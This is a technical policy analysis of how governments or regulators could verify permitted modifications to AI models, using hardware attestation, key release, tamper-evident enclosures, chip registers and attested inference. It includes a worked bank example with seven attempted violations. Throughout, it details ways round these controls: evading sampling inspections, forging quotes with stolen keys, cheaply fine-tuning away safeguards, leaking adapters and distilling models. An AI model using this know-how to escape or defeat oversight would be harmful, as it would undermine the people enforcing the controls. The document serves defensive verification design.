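Each altered device escapes with probability $1 - s/n$, and the holder needs all $k$ to escape. The results for a data centre with 10,000 accelerators are as follows.

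| Accelerators altered | Chance of detection if inspectors check 300 | Number to check for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | About 300 |
| 8, as in one server | 22% | About 3,100 |
| 1 | 3% | 9,500 |

Inspection works well against a state that wants to train a forbidden frontier model, because the state would have to alter thousands of chips. It works badly against a small modification, because one eight-GPU server is more than enough to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model, and 300 inspections would miss that server almost four times out of five.

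Even the 22% chance depends on choosing accelerators individually, which means opening about 270 of the 1,250 servers. If inspectors instead checked all eight accelerators in each server they opened, they would need to open only 38 servers, but their chance of finding the altered server would fall to 3%. The calculation also assumes that they recognize every altered device they check. If they recognize only half, the chance of detection falls from 95% to 78% for 100 altered devices, and from 22% to 11% for eight.

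Repeated visits help if tampering leaves a permanent mark. If inspectors checked a new random sample of 300 servers every month, they would have about a 95% chance of finding the single altered server within a year. But they might not find it until ten months after the state had finished its fine-tuning and copied the result elsewhere.

The state could also remove the evidence. Petrie and Aarne expect a cheating state to report a few altered devices as lost or unavailable for inspection. If the treaty let each side write off 1% of its accelerators a year without explanation, a side with 10,000 could remove 100, enough for twelve servers. A stricter rule would require each side to hand over every failed accelerator and would count a missing one as a violation.

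Inspectors must also confirm that they have the right machine. Senator Cotton's office describes chip smugglers who used hair dryers to peel the labels off servers with NVIDIA chips, then stuck the labels on dummy servers to fool auditors. Besides reading the label and examining the seals, an inspector should therefore send a nonce to the device being inspected and check the reply's signature against the registered key.

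### Keys that the manufacturer controls

Even a perfect enclosure would protect the key only from the holder. The manufacturer issues the certificates that make a quote believable. If Intel, or a thief with Intel's certificate-signing key, certified a key stored on a laptop, the laptop could sign quotes for a protected server that didn't exist. The certificates would lead correctly to Intel's root, and the laptop could fill in the expected measurements and the verifier's nonce.

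Manufacturers also sign the firmware that does the measuring. If that firmware had a hidden flaw, it could report the approved measurement while different code was running. A remote verifier receives only the firmware's report, so it would not detect the difference.

A government can order even an honest manufacturer to help it cheat. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American companies. Under a treaty between the United States and China, China would have to consider whether the US government could make one of these companies vouch for a false American record. The United States would have the same worry about records from Chinese chips.

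China would also worry about American chips in its own data centres. Hidden access could let an outsider read the weights of its models or switch off its machines. Petrie and Aarne mention a subtler kind of sabotage, in which the chips introduce occasional errors that slow AI development, and compare it to Stuxnet. Manufacturers already build chips with parts that buyers cannot inspect. Many Intel processors, for example, contain the Management Engine, a small closed-source processor used for functions such as theft prevention.

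### The dispute over NVIDIA's chips

The suspicion became a public dispute in 2025. In May, a bipartisan group of eight American lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act to stop AI chips from being smuggled to China (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025). The bill would require makers of AI chips to include a way of verifying a chip's location before exporting it.

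On 31 July, China's Cyberspace Administration summoned NVIDIA to explain "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. According to TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025), the agency cited the American proposals and said American AI experts had revealed that the technology to track NVIDIA's chips and shut them down remotely was mature. The statement quoted in the article contains no technical evidence that the H20 had either function.

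Nvidia denied it within days. Its post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* says that its GPUs have none of these and should never have them, because hackers could exploit any built-in control. It cites the Clipper Chip of 1993, an American encryption chip with a government backdoor that turned out to have serious flaws. The post was aimed at Washington as well as Beijing. BusinessLIVE's *Nvidia urges US against location verification, reiterates its chips have no backdoors* (2025) describes it as an appeal to American policymakers to drop proposals for such controls, none of which had yet become a formal rule.

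Neither side offered evidence that an outsider could check. The Chinese agency did not demonstrate a backdoor, and NVIDIA's chip designs are secret, so outsiders have to take its denial on trust. Remote kill switches and location tracking were also conflated in the argument. A kill switch would need some control over the chip, whereas software can estimate a chip's location without being able to stop the chip.

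Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the usual way to verify a chip's location. A server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, which replies with proof of its identity, and the server times the round trip. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, could not answer a server there in less than 25 milliseconds. A late reply does not prove that the chip is far away, because the network may be slow.

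This method relies on the same kind of key as attestation. If someone extracted the chip's key, another computer in Malaysia could use it to respond in the chip's place. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* criticizes the draft act for not specifying how anyone would verify location if the trusted execution environment were compromised.

NVIDIA then moved towards location checks. In December 2025 it launched Fleet Intelligence, software that shows data-centre operators the condition and location of their chips. The Decoder reported that NVIDIA presented it as a tool for managing GPU fleets, and that Beijing was suspicious of such technology. In January 2026, China restricted imports of the more powerful H200. BGR's *China Is Cracking Down On Nvidia Graphics Cards (For Good Reasons)* (2026) lists security among the possible motives, along with support for Chinese chip makers and bargaining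 over trade, so the restriction is weak evidence that Beijing had found a security problem.

In late 2026, Bill Foster, one of the act's sponsors, said NVIDIA representatives had told him privately that the company could build location tracking into its chips, according to the Israeli news site ynet, which cites *MIT Technology Review*. Foster also said they would not put a commitment in writing. The American chip industry's association, to which NVIDIA belongs, had called the act's requirements unworkable in March.

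On 30 November, NVIDIA announced that some AI cloud providers outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* says the tool will verify which chips they have and where, for audits by the US Commerce Department. The Korea Times' *Nvidia adds AI chip tracking, security chiefs ahead of Huang's hearings* (2026) reports that Fleet Intelligence already covers more than 100,000 chips. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to add the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet passed the bill, but it has passed an annual defence bill every year for more than half a century.

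None of this confirms that the H20 had a backdoor. Customers know about Fleet Intelligence, and a tool that reports a chip's location need not be able to read weights or stop a job. But within 18 months, political pressure had turned an optional monitoring tool into a condition for some foreign customers. Foster also plans a bill that would require chips to check for a valid licence before running, which is much closer to the remote control that NVIDIA said its chips should never have. Even a foreign government that accepts NVIDIA's denial about its current chips therefore has reason to worry about what American law may require of future chips or updates.

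### Depending less on one manufacturer

The parties could start by keeping their own list of keys. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party monitoring the manufacture of the chips should publish a table of the chips' public keys, so that outsiders can compare the tables. The verifier could then reject a quote signed with any unlisted key, even if the manufacturer certified it, and the manufacturer could no longer invent a chip. It might still have kept a copy of a listed chip's private key, so each chip should generate its own private key and never reveal it. The parties would have to confirm that the chip's design works that way.

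To do so, they could use the published designs and random chip scans that Petrie and Aarne propose for the guarantee processor. Random sampling would probably reveal that a manufacturer had altered every hundredth chip, but it could miss eight altered chips meant for one server. A detailed scan may also destroy the chip, so inspectors would have to judge the installed chips by others from the same batch. The installed chips would need sealed transport from the factory, which the 2024 memo leaves out of scope.

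A scan also can't find a weakness that is part of the design, because the chip would match the published design exactly. Petrie and Aarne warn that states may take part in designing the hardware that will later monitor them. For instance, a state could argue for a particular enclosure because it knows how to defeat that enclosure with a laser, or propose a circuit layout in which one wire subtly affects another.

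*Field-programmable gate arrays*, or FPGAs, offer partial protection against a manufacturer that wants to tamper with the signature check. The user of an FPGA decides after manufacture how its many similar blocks connect to form a circuit. The parties could publish the configuration and choose at random among several versions that do the same job, so the manufacturer would not know which blocks would perform the check. The regular layout may also make an altered block easier to spot in a scan. But the parts that load the configuration and store the key are often fixed, so a manufacturer could target those. FPGAs are also slower than dedicated circuits, which matters if they have to keep up with an accelerator.

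A majority vote among guarantee processors from three manufacturers would also reduce the risk. If each processor independently has a 5% chance of containing a hidden flaw that lets the same outsider dictate its answer, the chance that the outsider can dictate the majority's answer is about 0.7%.

| Approvals needed | Chance that the outsider can force a false approval | Chance that the outsider can block permitted work |
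|---|---|---|
| The only processor | 5% | 5% |
| Two of three | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| All three | 0.01% | 14% |

Requiring two of three processors to agree looks best when only false answers are counted. But a compromised processor might also damage the accelerator or leak data, and Petrie and Aarne note that adding manufacturers gives a saboteur more chances to get a compromised one into the machine. The processors would need to be strictly isolated and able only to vote.

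The manufacturers also have to be independent in practice. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of the AI accelerators now in use, and chips from different companies can share a factory, design software or a block of circuits bought from the same supplier. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all subject to American law, so signatures from all three would give China little more assurance than a signature from one of them. Signatures from an American processor, a Chinese one and one from a country that both accept would be more convincing. A guarantee processor that only checks signatures and hashes is far simpler than an accelerator, so an older factory could probably make it, and many more countries have those.

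## Copies and chips outside the system

If makers in three countries supply the guarantee processors, inspectors find every seal intact, and nobody has extracted a key, Government B can be confident that the model in Government A's data centre has changed only through permitted steps. But A could have a second copy of it, with the safeguards removed, running on a few gaming computers in an army office.

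### One model's history or every copy in the world

Let $G$ be the set of model versions inside the attested system and $W$ the set of all versions derived from $M_0$, wherever they are. A *lineage claim* is that every version in $G$ came from permitted steps. A *non-existence claim* is that every version in $W$ came from permitted steps, which means no forbidden variant exists anywhere.

The holder can support a lineage claim with attestation quotes, signed permissions and log entries. A claim that no secret copy exists would need evidence from every computer that could contain one, and unregistered computers provide none. Even an honest government cannot prove that it has no secret copy, because a dishonest government could present the same evidence.

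In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, the treaty volume that accompanies the technical flexHEG study, Aarne and Petrie (2025) similarly distinguish the narrow goal of ensuring that particular parties do nothing dangerous on particular machines from the broader goal of upholding a rule everywhere. They add that most real policy goals need at least some assurance of the broader kind.

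Aarne and Petrie argue that if verifiable records cover all or nearly all the significant work in a data centre, its operator can claim that no significant forbidden work took place there. This claim is useful for large training runs, but it leaves a large gap for fine-tuning, which can take too little compute to count as significant. A data centre with 10,000 GPUs has 240,000 GPU-hours available each day. If 1% of them went unexplained, that would be enough to repeat PAL\*M's fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B more than 500 times.

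### How a variant gets outside

The simplest way around the controls is to use a readable copy of the model made before they began. The bank's developer trained $M_0$ on ordinary machines, so copies may survive in backups, on engineers' test servers or with a cloud company. Encrypting the model at delivery leaves those copies readable.

No one can prove that they have deleted every copy of a model. A verifier can check that a particular disk no longer holds the model by sending enough random data to fill the disk, then asking for a hash of that data mixed with a fresh nonce. If the device has no other storage and no outside help, it can answer correctly only by overwriting the model. The test can't rule out copies on other disks.

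A copy can also leak after the controls begin. Aarne and Petrie estimate that breaking rules on how a model is trained would require compromising many chips, while breaking rules on fine-tuning would require only a few. An attacker may need to compromise only one device to extract a powerful model. The developer could give each customer a slightly different version of the weights, so that a leaked file could be traced to its source. That would help in court, but the file would still be in circulation.

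In *distillation*, someone collects a large number of the model's answers and trains another model, the student, to imitate them, which doesn't require access to the weights. The student may acquire many of the original's skills without its refusals, particularly if the collected answers contain none. Its weights come from a different starting model, so comparing files would not connect it to $M_0$. The parties therefore have to decide whether their rules treat the student as a version of $M_0$. A TEE can't prevent distillation, because it protects the weights but answers still go out to users.

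Once a model has been openly released, no one can show that no stripped version of it exists. By 2025, according to Gomes, the model-sharing site Hugging Face had more than two million public models, and its users increasingly published adapters and fine-tuned versions of their own. Programs such as Ollama and LM Studio run quantized models on home computers. If the bank had started from one of these public models, it could still prove which version answers its customers.

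Gomes takes this as an argument against relying on restriction alone, because some people who can't get a capable model through auditable channels will use foreign providers or unapproved tools. He cites a 2025 survey by the research company Gartner in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. The bank's own model could have a fully compliant lineage while its loan officers pasted letters into a different model.

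### What fine-tuning off the record costs

The table starts from a measurement in PAL\*M (2026), whose run on 52,000 examples took 268 minutes on one H100. The figures for larger models are rough estimates that assume the time grows in proportion to the number of parameters and that renting an H100 costs $3 an hour. The hardware column is for a trainer that stores the frozen weights in 4-bit form and trains only a LoRA adapter.

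| Parameters | Weights at 4 bits | Minimum hardware | H100 hours | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 4 gigabytes | One gaming card | 4.5 (measured) | $13 |
| 70 billion | 35 gigabytes | One 80-gigabyte GPU | About 40 | About $120 |
| 405 billion | 203 gigabytes | Four 80-gigabyte GPUs | About 230 | About $680 |

The gaming card would be slower than an H100 and might need a day. Mixture-of-experts models need a lot of memory but relatively little computation, because each token passes through only part of the network. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 500 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter, so it would fit on one server with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs.

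Removing safeguards can take far fewer than 52,000 examples. At PAL\*M's speed of 311 milliseconds per example, training the 8-billion-parameter model on ten hostile examples, ten times each, would take about half a minute, plus the time to load the model.

Most proposals for verifying AI computation are meant for workloads much larger than fine-tuning. Gomes notes that the EU's AI Act presumes a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than $10^{25}$ operations. Fully fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 52,000 examples of 500 tokens each takes about eight million times fewer operations. The 54 days of Llama 3 training on about 16,000 H100s used about 21 million GPU-hours, and fine-tuning the 405-billion-parameter model in the table would take about 0.001% of that.

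Aarne and Petrie accept part of this gap. They would probably exempt consumer graphics cards from the rules, although the best gaming cards are not dramatically weaker for AI than data-centre chips. People could fine-tune and run models on these cards, but not train a frontier model. They argue that the exemption is safe because malicious users would be unlikely to have the weights of a powerful model. That argument is reasonable for a model that has stayed encrypted since its creation, but it fails if the model has leaked or its developer has published it.

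They also argue that it may be enough to govern only the most capable models at any given time, because those with the most computing power will have the strongest models and can use them to build defences against weaker ones. But a stripped copy of today's best model is about as capable as the original, so the defenders have no lead over it until they train something better.

### Control from the first training step

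The key-release argument works only if nobody could have copied the first version in readable form. It is best to start protecting the weights before training, when they are still random numbers and useless to a thief. If an approved program encrypted every checkpoint from then on and the hardware's protections were never broken, no readable copy would ever exist outside the system.

The two governments could train a new $M_0$ this way in a jointly guarded facility, but they could not do this for a model that either government already has.

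Aarne and Petrie suggest using governed chips only to evaluate the finished model if the chips are scarce. This would produce trustworthy test results with much less special hardware. But it would not show what happened to readable copies during training, so it would be a poor basis for a treaty about later modifications.

A limit on outgoing data would slow a leak from an approved machine. Suppose the bank's server generates 1,000 tokens a second across all users. At about four bytes per token, that is 346 megabytes of text a day. If a sealed device on the only outgoing cable allowed no more than that, a hacker would need more than a year to smuggle out a 140-gigabyte model through the answers, or about 100 days if the model were in 4-bit form.

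The same limit gives little protection against smaller transfers. A rank-16 adapter covering all the main matrices of Llama-3.1-8B has about 42 million numbers, or 84 megabytes at 16 bits, and would pass through in less than six hours. If the base model is public, a thief needs only the adapter. Distillation is just as hard to stop, because 52,000 answers of 500 tokens each are only about seven hours of ordinary output. The serving program could count how much each user collects, but the bank could spread the questions over hundreds of employee accounts.

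### Registering chips

Every unreported run still needs a computer, so Aarne and Petrie propose a register of AI chips, data centres, chip factories and some of the factories' equipment. A census of existing chips could begin with manufacturers' sales records and companies' export-control records. It could cover nearly all the chips fairly easily, because a few multinational companies own most of them and house them in a limited number of large data centres. Manufacturers might then recall some of the older chips and add governed hardware.

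Inspectors would use the register to find out where to go and whom to hold responsible for a missing chip. Aarne and Petrie think it would be unnecessary only if governed chips were perfectly tamper-proof and always blocked violations, and if nobody worried about ordinary chips. They consider this combination very unlikely when governments first start relying on the technology.

They also concede that a census could not prove that a government has no secret data centre, since the government could pressure companies to falsify their records. They hope to reduce the unaccounted-for computing power to roughly the level of other marginal sources, such as consumer cards. That would be a good result for a treaty on frontier training, but it would still leave thousands of times more computing power than someone would need to violate a treaty on fine-tuning.

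The register also has to include chips from several countries. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman reports that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, none of which would appear in American sales records. He uses the figure to argue against new American chip controls, which he thinks would drive customers to Chinese suppliers.

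Smuggling removes chips from the register after their sale. In 2025 NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that any AI chips had been diverted, according to Transformer. Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* that on 3 December 2026 Huang told a Senate committee he believed smugglers were moving computers with NVIDIA chips into China. Erich Grunewald, who researches the subject, told Transformer that shipments range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000. A handful would be enough to fine-tune any model in the table above.

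### Checking where the chips are

Timing a chip's replies can reveal that it has left the country where its owner registered it. NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence is the largest attempt so far to check chip locations in practice, and it also shows that a chip's location proves little about a model.

The software is a small program, or agent, on each server that sends information about the hardware to a cloud service that NVIDIA runs. NVIDIA checks a chip's identity and configuration using the same attestation service and lists of approved measurements that it offers for confidential computing. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that this cryptographic check works on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. The agent also runs on the older Hopper chips, including the H100, but without that check. The article adds that NVIDIA has not said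 when the requirement for foreign cloud providers will take effect or how exactly it will verify locations.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy of location verification at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from Shenzhen, but not a registered data centre from a warehouse across town.

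The agent also runs on a server that its owner controls, so the owner can switch it off. NVIDIA would notice that the agent had stopped reporting, but would need another way to find out what the chip was doing. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that NVIDIA also plans physical checks at customers' sites after delivery, and that it has disclosed no penalties for failing to comply.

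Such checks depend on access. Huang told the senators that NVIDIA had stopped selling to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer under investigation for smuggling, after some attempts to inspect shipments were obstructed, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He also said NVIDIA had found no proof that Megaspeed had smuggled chips to China.

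A chip can stay in its registered place while someone in another country uses it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes an interim rule, issued by the US Commerce Department on 16 November 2026, on Chinese developers who rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. Enforcing the rule requires identifying the customer, which a location check can't do. Even a verified customer in a verified place could be removing a model's safeguards.

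As of early December 2026, American law had not settled what manufacturers must do. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42–0 in March, but press accounts disagree about that version's main requirement. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, following a press release from another House committee, reports that the bill would require the Commerce Department to implement location verification. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that the bill does not require location tracking or a remote off switch, and that existing security practices could satisfy it.

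The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the Senate's version of the annual defence bill contained the act. House leaders of both parties supported adding chip restrictions to the final bill, according to Lau and colleagues, but Congress had not passed it by 3 December. Lawmakers have circulated revised wording, so the March accounts may not describe the final text. According to ZDNet Korea, the March version gave the Commerce Department a year to write rules on reporting unauthorized chip movements. On that schedule, the rules might not be ready until late 2027. None of this legislation covers how models are modified.

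### Inspectors, informants and intelligence agencies

Aarne and Petrie propose verifying AI agreements much as governments already verify other treaties, by combining several kinds of evidence. Inspectors would visit random sites from the register to confirm that each chip is where it should be, that its seals are intact, and that nobody has assembled ordinary chips into a large unregistered cluster. They would also visit chip factories to check for undeclared production.

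Between inspectors' visits, tamper-resistant cameras could watch the racks without showing what the machines compute. Governed chips could record every time they lost power, and the owner would have to explain each gap. These measures would make it harder to take a chip away, alter it and put it back. But an inspector at a registered data centre will not find the gaming computers in the army office, because no register would list them.

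Employees may know about computers that inspectors never see. *Stop Stealing Our Chips* is an American bill that would give people who report illegal chip exports 10% to 30% of the resulting fines. It would also forbid employers to punish informants and require credible reports to lead to an investigation within 60 days. The Senate has passed the bill, but the House still has to vote, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. A similar reward for reporting forbidden modifications could work well at the bank, where an engineer can get a lawyer, call a regulator and receive part of the fine. An engineer in a secret state programme may face prison or worse for reporting, so a treaty would need a safe way to contact the inspectors and perhaps an offer of asylum.

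Violations that involve fewer people are less likely to be exposed. If each person who knew of a violation had a 2% chance of reporting it, the chance of exposure would be 98% for a project with 200 people and 6% for a project with three, which is enough people to fine-tune an existing model.

Intelligence agencies would look for sites and people outside the register. Aarne and Petrie suggest that agencies could examine satellite images for unexplained buildings, investigate possible front companies, and notice when AI researchers suddenly change their habits. Agencies have previously helped the International Atomic Energy Agency identify undeclared nuclear facilities. A covert frontier data centre could be detected in similar ways, since it needs a large building and a great deal of electricity. A few computers in an office would be harder to detect because they use only about as much power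 as a kitchen.

These methods support one another best when each would catch a violation for a different reason. Suppose a state has secretly altered one server in a large data centre. A single round of inspections might have a 3% chance of finding it and three participants a 6% chance of exposing it. If intelligence agencies had a 10% chance, the combined chance would be

$$1 - 0.97 \times 0.94 \times 0.90 \approx 18\%.$$

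The last figure is a guess, and the calculation assumes that the methods fail independently. A state that hides a project well from inspectors will probably also hide it well from spies. Even so, a government might hesitate to accept an 18% chance of sanctions for a minor advantage, though it might consider the risk well worth taking for a major one.

Governed chips would make misuse harder if they became universal, because even a stolen chip would block certain work. Until then, Aarne and Petrie expect verification to depend on non-technical consequences, such as an end to chip sales. They acknowledge that the people most likely to misuse AI are the least likely to care about sanctions.

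### Proving which model gave an answer

*Attested inference* can prevent a forbidden variant from passing as the approved model, even if the parties cannot prevent the variant from existing. It gives each answer a signature that only the machine running the approved version can produce.

After the bank's serving program loads the latest version in the log, it gets a quote covering the hashes of the weights, any adapter and the system prompt, along with a public key for signatures and another for encryption. One quote can cover the keys for a whole session, and an ordinary signature for each answer takes less than a millisecond. Getting a quote for every answer would be slow, since signing a quote took about a second in the PAL\*M tests.

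As in Cohere's service, the customer's software checks the quote and encrypts the question with the machine's public key. The program signs the question, the answer and the model's hash together. If the bank sends the question to a stripped variant on another machine, that machine can neither decrypt it nor sign a valid answer. If the bank edits the approved model's reply, the signature no longer matches.

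Someone has to check the signatures, and most bank customers never will. An app from the bank could display a green tick whether or not the check had passed. The regulator could publish its own checking software, or pose as a customer and check the signatures on a random sample of answers. Since the bank would not know which questions came from the regulator, it would risk being caught if it used the variant for even a small share of them.

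This removes much of the commercial reason to create a variant, because a company can't sell the variant's answers to customers who insist on proof, or use them where the law requires the approved version. But a signature protects only people who ask for one. If A's army wants a model that will help it break into foreign computers, its own staff will use the model, and they won't need proof that it is the approved one.

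## One permitted change and seven violations, followed through the whole system

Suppose the bank wants its 8-billion-parameter model to write better replies to loan applicants. This constructed example combines parts that different groups have built or proposed separately and extends NVIDIA's architecture to training. Its hashes are invented and shortened to four characters.

The contract allows the bank to fine-tune an adapter on approved data. The new version must then pass a set evaluation and get approval from two of three parties: the bank, the model's developer and a financial regulator. An outside company runs the key service, and each party keeps a copy of the log. The server is in a sealed enclosure that erases its keys if someone opens it.

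Version 1 is the purchased model. Its manifest lists the base weights (3f9a), the tokenizer (61b5) and the system prompt (0c7f). The manifest's own hash, a816, identifies the version.

### The permission and the quote

The bank turns its loan letters into 52,000 training examples. An approved screening program examines them inside a TEE and issues a certificate for the dataset. Permission to train requires at least two signatures. The bank and the developer sign, and the regulator does not.

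After training, the server produces a quote. The developer compares it with the permission.

| Field | Permission to train | Training quote |
|---|---|---|
| Current version | a816 | a816 |
| Base weights | 3f9a | 3f9a |
| Tokenizer | 61b5 | 61b5 |
| Operation | Adapter fine-tuning | Adapter fine-tuning |
| Training image | 77e0 | 77e0 |
| Settings, including the random seed | b41c | b41c |
| Dataset | d2c8 | d2c8 |
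| Screening certificate | 90fe | Not included |
| One-time number | 9047 | 9047, as the challenge |
| Rules and expiry | Version 5, valid for 14 days | Not included |
| GPU | Confidential mode required | Genuine, in confidential mode |
| Required evaluation | Test e6a3, at least 495 refusals out of 500 | Not included |
| New adapter | Not yet known | 8d04 |
| New version | Not yet known | c27e |
| Signed by | Bank and developer | The server's registered key |

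### From permission to log entry

Before the first run, the parties register 77e0 as a reference value, a step that NVIDIA also requires before its architecture releases real keys. The bank then starts the training image, and the key service sends a nonce. The service checks that the reply contains the nonce, that the signing key belongs to a registered server, and that the patch levels and GPU mode are acceptable. It also checks that the image's measurement matches the 77e0 in the permission and that nobody has used number 9047. Every check passes, so the service reserves the number in the log and releases the key to the base weights.

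The training program decrypts the weights, hashes them and checks that the result matches 3f9a, the hash in version 1's manifest. It then compares the hashes of the tokenizer, the settings and the dataset with those in the permission. PAL\*M (Chantasantitam and colleagues) leaves such comparisons to the verifier, who makes them after the run. The program in this example makes them before training so that it can refuse to train if a hash doesn't match.

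When training ends, the program writes a manifest for version 2 that lists the new adapter and the three old files. It encrypts the adapter, registers the new key and obtains the quote. The developer then follows PAL\*M's order of checks, verifying the signature, then the challenge, then the measurements of the image, the TDX module and the GPU, and finally the hashes of the inputs and outputs.

At this point only the evaluation program can get the key to the adapter. It sends 500 hostile requests to version 2, which refuses 496 of them, one more than the minimum. A second quote ties this result to version c27e, test e6a3 and attempt number 1. PAL\*M's evaluation quote covers the model, tokenizer, test data and score, but has no field for the test's settings. Here the manifest fixes the system prompt, and the measured evaluation program fixes the random choices.

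The developer and the regulator now sign an approval to use c27e. The approval also contains the hash of the evaluation quote. The log checks that the new version's parent, a816, is the latest version in the log and that two different listed parties have signed. It then adds version 2, and the server's counter rises from 1 to 2. The key service releases the adapter's key to the serving program, which compares the manifest it has loaded with a fresh copy of the latest log entry before answering anyone.

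Training and an exam-style test would take a little over four and a half hours at the speeds Chantasantitam and colleagues measured for a model of this size. Hashing and signing account for about 42 seconds of that. Waiting for people to sign will probably take longer than all the computation.

### Seven attempts to break the rules

| Violation | What prevents it | What reveals it | Can it go unseen? |
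|---|---|---|---|
| One altered data record | The training program compares the dataset's hash with the permission | A key release with no new version after it | Not if the bank alters the record after approval. A bad record that was already there can |
| A different base model | The training program compares the weights' hash with the manifest | A key release with no new version after it | No |
| Unapproved training code | The key service compares the image's measurement with the permission | The key service's record of the refusal | Not if the code is present at launch. An attack on approved code as it runs can |
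| Return to version 1 | The serving program checks the counter and the log | A quote for a816 when the log's latest version is c27e | Not if someone checks the quotes |
| Two parallel versions | The one-time number and the log's check of the parent | Two requests under one permission | Only if the log's operator shows different histories and nobody compares them |
| Training a plaintext copy on an undeclared machine | Key release, if no readable copy has ever escaped | Nothing inside the system | Yes |
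| A stolen server signing key | The sealed enclosure | A broken seal, or discovery of the theft | Yes, until someone discovers the theft |

Suppose the bank changes record 31,204 after the parties have signed. The dataset's hash becomes 5b17, and the program does not start training. In PAL\*M's run, a dataset of this size took up only 85 megabytes of memory, so the program can check it all before the first training step. If it read the records from disk instead, it would have the final hash only after the last record, more than four hours later, so it would have to keep the adapter inside protected memory until it had confirmed that the hash matched.

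The bank controls the network, so it could block the program's report of the mismatch. But the key service has already recorded that it released a key under permission 9047, so the developer can ask why no version 2 followed.

A harmful record is more dangerous if it was in the dataset before approval, because d2c8 is then the correct hash of a bad dataset. Ten such records would be one in every 5,200 records. Only the screening program or the evaluation could catch them, and both can miss them.

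Substituting the base model is less likely to work. The bank might download a public model that no longer refuses anything and offer it in place of the purchased one, but the file would not decrypt under the approved key. Even if it did, its hash would not be 3f9a.

If the bank adds a line to the training image that saves readable weights, the measurement changes and the key service refuses the request. NVIDIA's acceptance tests require the operator to keep a record of such a refusal and the changed measurement.

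An attack on approved code while it is running is harder to detect. Someone who exploits a bug in a machine-learning library could change the adapter after the program has hashed it, and the quote would still contain 77e0 and 8d04. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called EVOLVE that could detect this interference. A modified compiler routes nearly every memory write through a small monitor in the virtual machine's firmware, along with calls whose destination the program determines only as it runs. If code from outside the requested operation writes to the output, the monitor changes a status flag from 1 to 0, and the quote covers that flag.

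EVOLVE is not ready for the bank's training run. Chantasantitam and colleagues tested it only on a CPU, with decision trees and small neural networks of up to 29 megabytes. Requests took 1.07 times as long on average for the trees and 2.13 times as long for the networks. The monitor cannot detect what a GPU writes to memory. NVIDIA's drivers also need an operating-system kernel, which the prototype does not support. Even a working version would protect the record better than the weights, because the developer might read the flag after an attacker had copied the model.

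Using an adapter makes it easier to return to version 1. NVIDIA's tests check that a retired key stops working after a model changes, but the key service can't retire the key to the base weights, because version 2 uses the same file. Running version 2 without its adapter gives version 1. The protection therefore depends on the serving program, which must load every file in the latest manifest or none. The training program could add another barrier by re-encrypting the base weights under a new key, so the key service could retire the old one.

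A server already running version 1 when the log added version 2 may also keep running version 1 until its authorization expires, though anyone who asked for the server's quotes would see this.

The bank could try to create two parallel versions by starting the same training run on two servers. The key service has already reserved number 9047 for the first server, so the second never gets the key. If the service marked the number as used only when training finished, both runs could succeed, and the bank could keep whichever adapter it preferred.

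Reserving the number early means that a power cut can leave the bank with a partly trained adapter and a permission it has already used. The rules could let the bank resume from its latest encrypted checkpoint. But it might then try to resume from that checkpoint twice, on different servers, so the key service would have to assign each resumption to one server and record it.

A plaintext copy on an undeclared machine defeats every check above, because that machine never requests a key, a permission or a log entry. If the altered model later turns up, the developer may still be able to show where it came from. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) describes a test of whether one model descends from another, based on their weights and a set of probe data. The probe data need not be the original training data, since similar material worked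 about as well. But the method checks claims that someone submits with the models, so it can't find a model that nobody has reported.

The server's signing key is the most damaging one to steal. With it, the bank could forge a quote showing that image 77e0 is running, insert a laptop's public key and receive the key to the base weights. The bank would then have the plaintext copy that key release was supposed to prevent, and the key service's log would show an ordinary release to a registered server. A forged quote for the serving image would be harder to spot than one for the training image, because the serving program doesn't need new permission each time it restarts.

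Schnabl and colleagues suggest running each step on several manufacturers' hardware, so that the parties can decide later which attestation to trust. They warn that this weakens secrecy, since one broken TEE is enough to leak the model. Suppose two TEEs each have an independent 5% chance of being broken. If the developer requires matching quotes from both, the chance that the bank can forge a complete record is 0.25%. However, the chance that at least one TEE leaks the weights rises from 5% to almost 10%.

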